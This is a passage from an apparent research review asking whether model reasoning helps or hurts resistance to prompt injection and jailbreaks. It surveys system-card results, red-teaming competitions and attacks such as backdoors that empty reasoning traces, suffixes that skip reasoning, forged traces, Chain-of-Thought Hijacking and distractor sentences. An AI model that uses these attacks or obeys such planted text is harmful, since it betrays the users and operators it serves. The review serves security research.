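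Such a defence could come from training that has nothing to do with reasoning, which is the main problem with comparing models. The models in each pair differ in other ways too. Meta trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, while NVIDIA trained Nemotron, which has 49 billion. Qwen2.5-Coder, unlike QwQ, specialises in programming. The DeepSeek models match best, since both have 671 billion parameters, but the training that taught R1 to reason could also have changed what it refuses.

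The samples are small too. All six tree-of-attacks percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine prompts sampled three times each. If so, DeepSeek-R1 failed 22 times out of 27 and DeepSeek-V3 failed once. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but nine prompts are weak evidence about tree-of-attacks prompts in general.

Krishna and colleagues also speculate that reasoning models try to make sense of the whole input, including a strange suffix that other models would ignore. Testing this would require checking whether the models discuss the suffix in their reasoning traces, because success rates alone are not enough.

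### The same model with and without thinking

Testing the same model with thinking on and off avoids most of the differences that come with comparing separate models. Anthropic includes such tests in its system cards, which are its published reports on a model's capabilities and safety. It calls the setting with more reasoning "extended thinking" ("on" below) and the default without it "standard thinking" ("off" below).

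Turning thinking on or off makes little difference when users ask for something harmful without disguising it. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 99.06% of such requests with thinking on and 98.45% with it off, with overlapping margins of error.

Prompt injection produces larger differences, though not always in the same direction. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, except those for the earlier computer-use attacker, which come from the Claude Opus 4.5 card. They give attack success without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

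| Task | Attempts allowed | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.5 | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, earlier attacker | 1 | Sonnet 4.5 | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 1 | Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | 1 | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 35.4% |
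| Computer use, stronger attacker | 1 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Browser use | 10 | Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Browser use | 10 | Opus 4.5 | 18.8% | 16.2% |
| Browser use | 10 | Opus 4.6 | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Tool use (ART benchmark) | 100 | Opus 4.6 | 21.7% | 14.8% |

Anthropic built the browser test itself and ran the coding and computer-use tests with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to the model and comes from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark in the last row. The benchmark replays attacks that people devised in a public competition and that worked on several models.

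On the ART benchmark, thinking made Opus 4.6 easier to attack. Anthropic says that thinking made earlier Claude models more resistant, and that it saw no such reversal in its other injection tests of Opus 4.6. Gray Swan keeps the test scenarios and the model's responses private, so Anthropic could not find out which attacks were responsible. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the gap of 6.9 percentage points between the results with and without thinking is little more than one scenario's share of the total.

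The claim about earlier models does not hold across all of Anthropic's tests. In the browser test, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were both easier to attack with thinking on. The test had 389 scenarios, so the percentages for Sonnet 4.5 correspond to successful attacks in 211 scenarios with thinking on and 192 with it off. For Opus 4.5, the counts were 73 and 63. Opus 4.6 was harder to attack with thinking on, with successful attacks in 8 scenarios compared with 11. All three differences could be due to chance.

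Sonnet 4.5's results on computer use are harder to dismiss. Thinking halved the success rate of single attempts by the earlier version of Shade, but more than doubled the rate for the stronger version that later replaced it at Anthropic and Gray Swan. Testing with only one attacker would have led to a confident conclusion about thinking that results from the other would have contradicted. Anthropic describes the new attacker as optimised against Claude, so it may have learned attacks that work especially well on a model that thinks. However, both Opus models did somewhat better against the same attacker with thinking on, so this explanation is incomplete.

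Persistent attackers reduce the benefit further. With 200 attempts at each goal, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 on 78.6% of goals with thinking on and 85.7% with it off, which correspond to 11 and 12 of 14 goals. Against Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 92.9% in both settings. Thinking's advantage over many attempts was clearest in the coding test, where the percentages are consistent with attacks succeeding against Sonnet 4.5 on 28 of 40 goals with thinking and 35 without.

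Second-hand accounts of the system cards for newer Claude models report small differences between attack success rates with and without thinking. Hugobowne's summary, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, gives single-attempt success rates on computer use of 0.43% with thinking and 0.39% without for Claude Mythos Preview, and 12.0% with and 14.4% without for Sonnet 4.6. Its figures for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's own. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards on succeeded with thinking and none without, across 129 environments. Rates this close to zero can't show much about the effect of thinking, because the model and its safeguards stop nearly every attack in either setting.

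The choice of model usually makes more difference than the setting, as Yin and colleagues found with requested effort. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a comparison from the Claude Opus 5 system card. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.9% against Sonnet 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6-Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6-Luna. Since all of these models can reason, the comparison suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than whether it reasons.

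All of these tests treat thinking as either on or off. They do not report how many tokens the models used, so they can't show whether successful attacks came with unusually long traces, as in OpenAI's data.

### Public competitions

Competitions expose models to far more attacks than developers' own tests do, and the attackers have a financial reason to succeed. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a competition with a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk or shopping agent. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

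The organisers call their evidence on inference compute inconclusive. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini's robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't reason. The Gemini comparison has the same weakness as Krishna and colleagues' pairs, since the models also differ in ways other than reasoning. The Claude and o3-mini comparisons avoid that problem, but the paper describes the differences only in words, without giving their size or uncertainty.

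Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena required participants to hide instructions in content such as emails, web pages and code files. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

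The organisers switched thinking off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini, and Haiku had the worst result of the three Claude models, but this doesn't establish that thinking makes models easier to attack. Haiku is also the smallest and least capable of those three, which could explain its result. Gemini and Kimi both had thinking on and scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general capability does.

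In their one direct comparison, made after the competition, they replayed 2,449 successful attacks against Kimi K2 with and without thinking. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without, a difference of roughly 120 attacks. This may understate the benefit of thinking, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the thinking version but none developed against the non-thinking version. But the two versions may differ in training, and replaying fixed attacks doesn't measure how well thinking protects against an attacker who adapts to it.

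In both competitions, some participants forged part of the model's reasoning trace by planting text that concluded the harmful action was acceptable. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in the later competition into 27 strategies and found that this one had the highest success rate, 4.3% across 13,878 uses. Since most of the models had thinking off, the result doesn't show whether a model that writes its own trace is more or less likely to accept a forged one.

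Dziemian and colleagues planned to test models with and without thinking in the next competition and to study how successful injections affect the reasoning trace. Gray Swan has run several more rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the organisers also record how many tokens each model uses, they could check whether the same attack succeeds more often when traces are longest, which OpenAI's outlier analysis left open.

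## Controlled tests of inputs that shorten reasoning

Trace lengths recorded after the fact can't show whether reasoning less makes a model easier to attack. An experiment that changes the input to make the model reason less gives better evidence. It should check separately whether the trace is shorter, whether the answer is less accurate, and whether the answer is less safe. A shorter trace doesn't guarantee a less accurate or less safe answer, because a model may solve an easy problem or refuse a harmful request with little reasoning.

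### "Think Less"

Zaremba and colleagues built Think Less on a prompt that their red-teamers had found. They combined it with a 64-example many-shot attack, which was enough to defeat the models when they reasoned little. For comparison, they ran an ordinary many-shot attack at the same levels of requested effort. They list the test among their mathematics tasks.

The Think Less attack clearly reduced the compute o1-mini used and succeeded more often than the ordinary attack. The larger o1-preview kept more of its reasoning and resisted the attack better, although Zaremba and colleagues warn that a different prompt might work on it. They plotted the results but gave no success rates in the text.

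Because both attacks ran at the same requested effort, the difference in success comes from their wording. The shorter trace may not be the cause, since text that discourages thinking might also make the attacker's answer more persuasive. The model that lost more compute also failed more often, which is consistent with shortening as the cause, but there were only two models. Researchers could test this with budget forcing, by running Think Less while making the model reason to its usual length. If the attack then did no better than the ordinary one, the shortening was responsible for the difference.

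An attack that cuts a model's reasoning to almost nothing may also leave the model unable to carry out the attacker's instruction.

Think Less also raised a doubt about OpenAI's main result. If the other attacks had worked by shortening the trace, a developer who requested more effort might not have received it. Zaremba and colleagues checked for this and found that most of their attacks hardly changed how much the models reasoned, so shortening does not explain why those attacks worked.

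The one advantage they see for the defender is that a monitor can flag an unusually short trace. The flag is less useful if ordinary requests often produce short traces too. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 requests contain an attack, and the monitor flags all 10 along with 5% of the harmless requests. Only about 2% of its roughly 510 flags are then attacks. A developer whose product does one narrow task could set a better threshold than the provider of a general chatbot, who must expect many requests that need no thought. The flag also comes too late to stop an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

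### A backdoor that removes the trace

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can remove the reasoning trace far more reliably. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in five open reasoning models: Marco-o1, QwQ and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. They started with 400 questions, each with a trace and an answer. They left 200 intact, and in the other 200 they added a trigger to the question and deleted the trace. They then trained the models on the mixture, either to imitate the examples or to prefer responses with a trace when the question was clean and responses without one when it contained the trigger.

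One trigger was an everyday four-word question at the end of the prompt, which a user would be unlikely to notice. It made the models leave the reasoning trace empty on 92.9% to 100% of 1,000 test inputs, depending on the model and training method. The models still reasoned at least 96.4% of the time without the trigger, so testing them on ordinary questions would probably not reveal the tampering.

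The table gives the share of problems that three of the models solved without the trigger and then with it, after training by imitation.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Marco-o1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (primary-school maths) | 94.0% → 15.2% | 80.4% → 28.8% | 94.4% → 39.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 93.0% → 25.0% | 89.0% → 23.8% | 87.0% → 35.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 53.3% → 16.7% | 16.7% → 10.0% | 33.3% → 10.0% |
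| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.1% → 12.5% | 23.2% → 7.1% | 37.5% → 14.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so Marco-o1's drop there is from five correct answers to three. The other losses are large.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the trigger has little effect on easy problems. When they sorted the maths problems by difficulty, DeepSeek-R1-7B lost 3.2% of its accuracy on the basic ones and 82.7% on the hardest. Their benchmark results don't fit this well, because the same model's accuracy fell most on primary-school maths. This may be because the triggered model averaged only 18 tokens in the main test, compared with 1,487 without the trigger. That leaves little room for working, even in the answer, and a simple word problem may need a few lines of it.

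In early 2025, the researchers also tried asking the models to answer without thinking. This never emptied the reasoning traces of QwQ or the DeepSeek models, but it emptied Marco-o1's 56.2% of the time.

### The "unthinking vulnerability"

A later version of the work, *To Think or Not to Think* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues), traces the weakness to the markers that open and close the reasoning trace. In training, a model learns that an answer follows the closing marker. If its context already contains an empty reasoning section, the model tends to continue as though the reasoning were complete. Zhu and colleagues call this the unthinking vulnerability.

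In one test, researchers edited the template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. When they put an empty reasoning section in the template, seven open models skipped their reasoning on at least 90% of the AIME problems. Their output length and accuracy both fell by roughly 80%. Outsiders cannot normally edit a template, so the test shows a weakness but not how an attacker could exploit it.

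The later version adds an attack that doesn't change the model's training. The attacker uses an automated search to find a suffix, a short string of tokens added to the end of the prompt, that makes the model write the empty reasoning section itself. The search requires full access to a model's parameters. An attacker without access to the target's parameters can run the search on related open models, and the resulting suffix may also work on the target.

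The table gives the range across models. Accuracy lost is relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% correct counts as a 25% loss.

| Attack | Traces skipped, MATH-500 | Accuracy lost, MATH-500 | Traces skipped, AIME | Accuracy lost, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 98–100% | 22–77% | 90–100% | 71–90% |
| Suffix made for each problem | 86–100% | 27–59% | 73–100% | 58–100% |
| Suffix made on related models | 75–94% | 29–42% | 73–83% | 62–88% |

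Skipping the reasoning trace reduced most models' accuracy much more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. This result supports the claim about difficulty better than the first version's benchmarks do.

However, the size of the loss differs between the two versions. With the backdoor, DeepSeek-R1-7B lost about 73% of its accuracy on MATH-500 in the first version and 28% in the later one, though it almost always skipped its trace in both. The later model may have done more of its working in the answer. Either way, how often a model skips its trace poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses.

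The same suffix can work on many problems. Zhu and colleagues searched for suffixes using only ten MATH-500 problems, and these suffixes left the reasoning trace empty on 92% to 98% of the other 490 across four sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tests on unseen models also stayed within that family, so they are weak evidence of how well the suffixes would work on a target that differs more from the models used in the search. The attacker must also know which markers the target uses, which is why Zhu and colleagues say the attack cannot currently be applied to closed models such as o1.

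These tests put the suffix directly after a maths question. Users gain nothing from a worse answer to their own question, so the attack matters mainly where someone else can add text to the prompt. The rival seller in the car-seat example could add text only through a product review, which would be surrounded by other text and some distance from the end of the prompt. A suffix that works at the end of a prompt may not work inside a review.

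### Routers and models that choose when to think

Plain requests failed in early 2025, but that result may not hold for current Claude models, in which a short phrase from the developer or user can suppress thinking. A phrase that saves a developer money could also help an attacker if the model gives it similar weight when it appears in a web page. To test this, researchers would need to put the phrase in content that the user did not write and record whether the model thinks, how many tokens it uses and whether the answer changes.

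A router such as the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 gives an attacker a target before any reasoning begins. An attacker could, in principle, add text that makes a difficult request look routine so that the router sends it to the fast model, or raise the cost of a simple request by making it look difficult enough for the reasoning model.

An experiment on routers would need an extra comparison because the fast model may differ from the reasoning model in its safety training as well as in how much it reasons. If an attack succeeded after the router switched to the fast model, researchers would have to send the same attack directly to each model to learn which difference mattered. They would also need to know which model the router chose, since a change in the answer could have other causes.

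### Replies that end without an answer

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) identified another fault, the "thinking-stopped" vulnerability, in DeepSeek-R1. Certain prompts containing long stretches of ready-made reasoning led the model to return a trace followed by an empty answer.

A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers attributed the problem to an early closing marker. According to the paper, the model generated the marker at once, skipped its reasoning and began a summary. The summary filled the part of the output meant for reasoning, leaving nothing for the answer.

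Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in three ways:

- They induced the model to write the closing marker early. The trace broke off at that point, but the reply was not empty. The reasoning simply carried on in the answer.
- They set a very low limit on the length of the answer. If the text in the trace had really been a summary, the limit should have shortened it, but the trace stayed about as long as before.
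- They took the trace from a failed reply and asked the model to continue it. The model added nothing, as if it had finished. When they put a closing marker after the same trace, the model wrote a normal answer.

They concluded that the marker that ends the reasoning was missing rather than early. The model finishes its reasoning and then stops generating text before it starts the answer, so everything it wrote counts as reasoning and the answer is empty.

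Cui and Zuo illustrate these tests with examples but don't say how often they repeated them. The last test is still persuasive, because adding one marker to a failed reply restored the answer. It also shows that "thinking-stopped" is a misleading name, since the model completes its trace but the user gets no answer. A simple check for empty answers would catch this fault, which a monitor for short traces would miss.

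The earlier attack on this fault was cumbersome because it needed more than 2,000 tokens of planted text on average, and it succeeded 65% of the time. Cui and Zuo compressed the text to 723 tokens. The shorter version worked when it was the whole prompt but failed when a legitimate user's question came first, which is the situation a prompt injection has to work in.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

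Cui and Zuo built a shorter attack from their first test. Its 109 tokens of planted text give the model a vague, laborious problem and lead it to write a closing marker almost immediately. The software then treats the rest of the reasoning as the answer. If that reasoning is long enough, it uses up the answer's length limit before the model gets to the user's question. They call this "reasoning token overflow".

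The tests covered DeepSeek's own service and a copy of the model hosted by another company, Volcano Engine, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. Most recorded reasoning traces were shorter than 50 tokens. Under the conditions most favourable to the attack, an average of 96% of replies did not contain the correct answer. The attack worked better when the limit on answer length was lower, though it could still fill a 5,000-token answer.

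The trace looks short here only because the software counts most of the reasoning as part of the answer. The model may still reason for thousands of tokens, so the attack can raise the bill as well as damage the answer. The result also depends on how a company runs the model. The official service and the unofficial copies that Cui and Zuo examined recognised different closing markers, and text designed for the official service did not trigger the overflow on the copies.

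Models can also continue reasoning in their answers without an attacker. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied methods that save money by inserting a closing marker once the model seems ready to answer. They tested four open models on mathematics and science problems. In 1% to 34% of runs on average, depending on the model and method, the model kept reasoning in the answer and later produced a second closing marker.

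One 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never wrote a second end-of-reasoning marker when it had closed the trace by itself. When an inserted marker cut off more than 90% of the trace, the model wrote a second one about 40% of the time. It tended to write more text before the second marker when more of its reasoning had been cut off.

The extra reasoning, which the recorded trace left out, also seems to have improved the answers. Koh and colleagues increased the 14-billion-parameter model's attention to the inserted marker. In the 99 MATH-500 runs where reasoning had continued into the answer, the average answer then shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

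This complicates the BoT results, because Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the trace was empty. After preference training, their 14-billion-parameter model skipped the trace on 99.8% of triggered inputs but still wrote 641 tokens on average. Some of that text may have been reasoning, so researchers have to read the answer as well as count the tokens in the trace to know how much reasoning an attack removes.

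### Short traces and safe answers

Tests of BoT and the suffix attacks show that removing the trace can make answers less accurate, but they used mathematics and programming problems, not harmful requests. Evidence on safety is mixed. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often with thinking on than off in almost all the models it tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) concludes instead that reasoning makes models safer because they reflect and check their work. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer therefore can't count on a shorter trace to help.

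Moving the reasoning trace into the answer can be more useful to such an attacker than shortening it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found greater safety problems in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its final answers. Cui and Zuo used the overflow to push harmful reasoning into the answer, where the user could read it. They give examples of successful attacks but no success rate, so the method's reliability is unclear.

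Ending a trace early can even improve an answer. Zhu and colleagues used the unthinking vulnerability as a tool for the model's owner. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the trace every 200 tokens and inserted the closing marker when it judged the reasoning sufficient. On MATH-500, this shortened the output of four DeepSeek-R1 models by about 70% and slightly improved their accuracy.

The researchers then told the second model to stop any reasoning that looked risky, using the same closing marker that ruined maths answers in the attacks. On StrongREJECT, this cut the success rate of attacks from 81.5% to 1.9% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model and from 34.5% to 0.3% for the largest.

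The second model based the stopping point on what the first had written, whereas an attacker's suffix removes the reasoning regardless of its content. The safety gain could come from how the stopping point was chosen, from the shorter trace, or from both. Stopping other traces at random points, but equally early on average, would help separate these two effects.

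## Controlled tests of inputs that divert reasoning and corrupt the answer

Token counts can't show whether a model reasoned about the right question, so researchers testing diversion attacks have to examine what the trace is about or control its content directly.

### The distraction attack

OpenAI's automated attacker diverted its target without being instructed to try this. Zaremba and colleagues report that it sometimes gave the target work unrelated to the rules the target was supposed to apply, and the target could then use an abnormally large amount of compute. They call this a "distraction attack".

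They describe it in a few sentences and don't give a success rate, identify the task or say how often the attacker tried it. They print several of the attacker's prompts in an appendix but don't label any of them as a distraction. An attacker with up to 25 attempts may also succeed for reasons unrelated to its latest idea. The observation fits their finding that attacks succeeded more often in unusually long runs, but it doesn't show that distraction works better than the attacker's other methods.

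### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that targets models' refusals by diverting their reasoning. ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.) The attack embeds a harmful request in a long, harmless puzzle, so the model reasons at length about the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before it answers the request.

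A second language model writes the prompts. After each attempt, it receives feedback on whether the target refused and how long the target reasoned, then revises the prompt to get longer reasoning and a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues used 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and also ran three earlier jailbreaks for reasoning models for comparison. The table gives attack success rates.

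| Target | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The attack also reached 100% against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. All eight models date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for their successors. The attacker revised its prompts, so the rates don't measure how often a single prompt works. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers counted as harmful. It was also one of the targets, and Zhao and colleagues name it as an example of the attacking model.

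The success rates alone don't show that diversion is what makes the attack work. The attack lengthens the trace, fills it with a puzzle and disguises the harmful request as part of that puzzle, and disguise by itself is an old way of getting past refusals.

A pilot study comes closer to testing length alone. The open model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged long step-by-step reasoning. This seems to conflict with the budget-forcing experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which trace length made almost no difference to refusals. The results may differ because the pilot lengthened the trace by changing the prompt, and an instruction to work through a request step by step may itself make the model more likely to comply. The two studies also used different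 models.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the requested effort on GPT-5-mini, using 50 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The highest and lowest rates differ by four requests, so the test shows no clear benefit from more effort but doesn't rule out a modest one.

### A weaker refusal signal

To find out why the attack works, Zhao and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. For every token it processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions, subtracted the average for harmless ones and so obtained a "refusal direction", a pattern that tends to accompany refusals. The strength of the signal at a given token is

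R = h · v

where h is the activation at that token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. A larger R means that the activation points further in the direction of refusal.

Removing this direction from the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it for harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. These interventions show that the signal matters for refusal, but neither involved a long trace, so they don't show that puzzles weaken the signal.

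For that, the researchers paired one puzzle with harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests in a simple jailbreak template. They cut text from the middle of the model's reasoning about the puzzle to produce traces of six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. In the later layers, R fell as the trace grew for both kinds of harmful request and hardly changed for harmless ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern more faintly with traces of up to 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call the effect "refusal dilution".

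This test holds the prompt fixed, which the attack itself doesn't. However, the researchers measured R at the end of the puzzle reasoning and left out the later part of the trace, where the model had considered the request. A signal that is weak while the model solves a puzzle might recover once it turns to the request. The test also used only puzzle reasoning. Without traces of equal length about the request, it can't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length.

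The researchers also examined the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. The ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle text in the prompt fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth.

They then picked the 60 heads in which this ratio fell most consistently. Disabling heads from this group weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number at random, and heads in earlier layers had the larger effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack undermines a specific set of heads that safety depends on. The experiment supports the narrower claim that these heads help produce the refusal signal, because it didn't measure whether the model complied, and disabling a head is a cruder change than shifting its attention.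 A more direct test would force the heads to keep attending to the request during a long puzzle to see whether the model refuses again. The paper suggests something similar as a defence but doesn't test it.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Diversion can also corrupt answers unrelated to safety rules. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short sentences that make a model answer a mathematics problem incorrectly when added to the end of it. They call the method CatAttack because one of the sentences is a fact about how much cats sleep.

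Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so the researchers searched for attacks using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o proposed changes to a problem, V3 tried to solve the altered version, and a judge checked the result, for up to 20 rounds. V3 failed on altered versions of 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong. A manual check found that only about 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, so some of R1's errors may have been reasonable answers to a different question.

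The researchers selected three sentences from the successful attacks, each of which could follow any problem, and tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows how much each sentence multiplied the error rate of R1 and of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about saving money | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Fact about cats | 1.0× | 1.24× |
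| Question suggesting a wrong answer | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The fact about cats had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's abstract claims that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The combined result is also weaker than it looks, because it counts a failure when any of the three sentences led to one. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% on this measure. But with nothing added to the problem, a model with a 1.5% chance of error would fail at least once in three independent runs 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, slightly above its reported 8.0%. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, which would lower both chance figures, and Rajeev and colleagues may have allowed for the extra runs without describing how. The results for single sentences avoid this problem and suggest that the advice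 and the suggested answer have a real effect, but on R1 it amounts to one or two extra errors per 100 problems.

The suggested answer is closer to a false hint than to an irrelevant distraction. In one example, R1 correctly found the side of a triangle to be 61, using 2,346 tokens. When the problem ended with a question about whether the answer might be around 175, R1 used 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because that was the suggested answer.

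The advice about saving money is a better test of diversion. On a problem about a function, R1 used 5,602 tokens without the advice and 11,291 with it, and the second time it dropped a condition that it had applied correctly before. A single pair of runs could differ this much by chance. Across the test, R1's responses at least doubled in length 16.2% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often they would have doubled without an added sentence, or whether the longer responses were the ones with wrong answers.

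### Distractors without an attacker

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest task, the prompt begins with a statement that the reader has two items, such as an apple and an orange, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. One to five distractors appear in between, either statements full of numbers or snippets of code. The answer is always two. The task had 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

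They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" set-up, they requested larger or smaller budgets. In the "natural" set-up, they left the budget unchanged, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The natural set-up compares long and short runs on the same input, on a small scale, which OpenAI's outlier analysis did not do.

Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning. With numerical distractors, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, in both set-ups. With code distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers requested more reasoning, and fell less in the natural set-up. Since accuracy fell when the researchers raised the budget, extra reasoning probably caused at least some of the errors. The larger requests also included phrases such as "think harder", which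 may have made the question seem harder than it was.

DeepSeek-R1's results have a different explanation. With five numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but requesting more reasoning did not cause a similar drop. This is the expected pattern if following a distractor early on made some responses both longer and wrong.

OpenAI's o3 was steadier than the other two models. Longer reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy with numerical distractors in the natural set-up and raised it with code distractors in the controlled set-up. It also wrote shorter traces than the others with numerical distractors, which may partly explain its stability. Accuracy did not decline this way on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. The effect therefore depends on the distractor and the task.

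In the reasoning traces, a model follows the distractors, considers the simple answer at some point, then returns to the distractors and answers wrongly. Gema and colleagues observe that the models try to use all the information in the prompt. This is useful when every sentence matters, but it would also help an attacker who can add sentences.

### Thoughts inserted into the trace

All of these experiments change the prompt, so its wording might affect the answer in some way other than by diverting the reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, avoided this by leaving the question unchanged and writing the beginning of the trace themselves, so any loss of accuracy must come from the inserted text. The model had to continue from that text, but the trace was still open, so it could identify the inserted text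 as unhelpful and start again.

They inserted four kinds of thought:

- rambling that contained no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that reached a wrong answer

The main tests used five versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and problems in mathematics, science and programming. The large models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked whether a given thought was about the question, but they often continued the same reasoning when it appeared at the start of their own traces. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy after a thought was inserted.

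Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after they inserted an unrelated thought, cut to a tenth of its original length. In 28 of them, the model continued the unrelated thought. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only checked the steps and didn't notice that it was solving the wrong problem. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes barely helped. Ending the inserted thought with a sentence about thinking again helped more, especially when the thought was a wrong solution, but accuracy stayed far below normal.

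Inserting short, unrelated thoughts also reduced accuracy more in larger models. With them, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although accuracy rose with model size when no thought was inserted.

The researchers then turned the method into an attack. The user asked a harmless question, and the inserted thought contained one of 200 harmful HarmBench requests with a short jailbreak worded as the model's own thinking. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered the harmless question or refused the harmful request. In each of three model families, the smallest model resisted most often and returned to the user's question most often. When the researchers instead put the harmful request and a nearly identical jailbreak in the user's message, the larger DeepSeek models resisted more often than the smaller ones.

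The reversal suggests that resisting an attack in the prompt and abandoning a bad line of reasoning are separate skills. Yang and colleagues report that larger models have a stronger tendency to continue an inserted thought, but this does little to explain the failure. Larger models may be better at picking up and extending text in their context, or training may have taught them to rely more on their own traces. No experiment in the paper separates these possibilities. The DeepSeek versions also differ in base model as well as size, since the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models derive from Meta's Llama and the others from Alibaba's Qwen.

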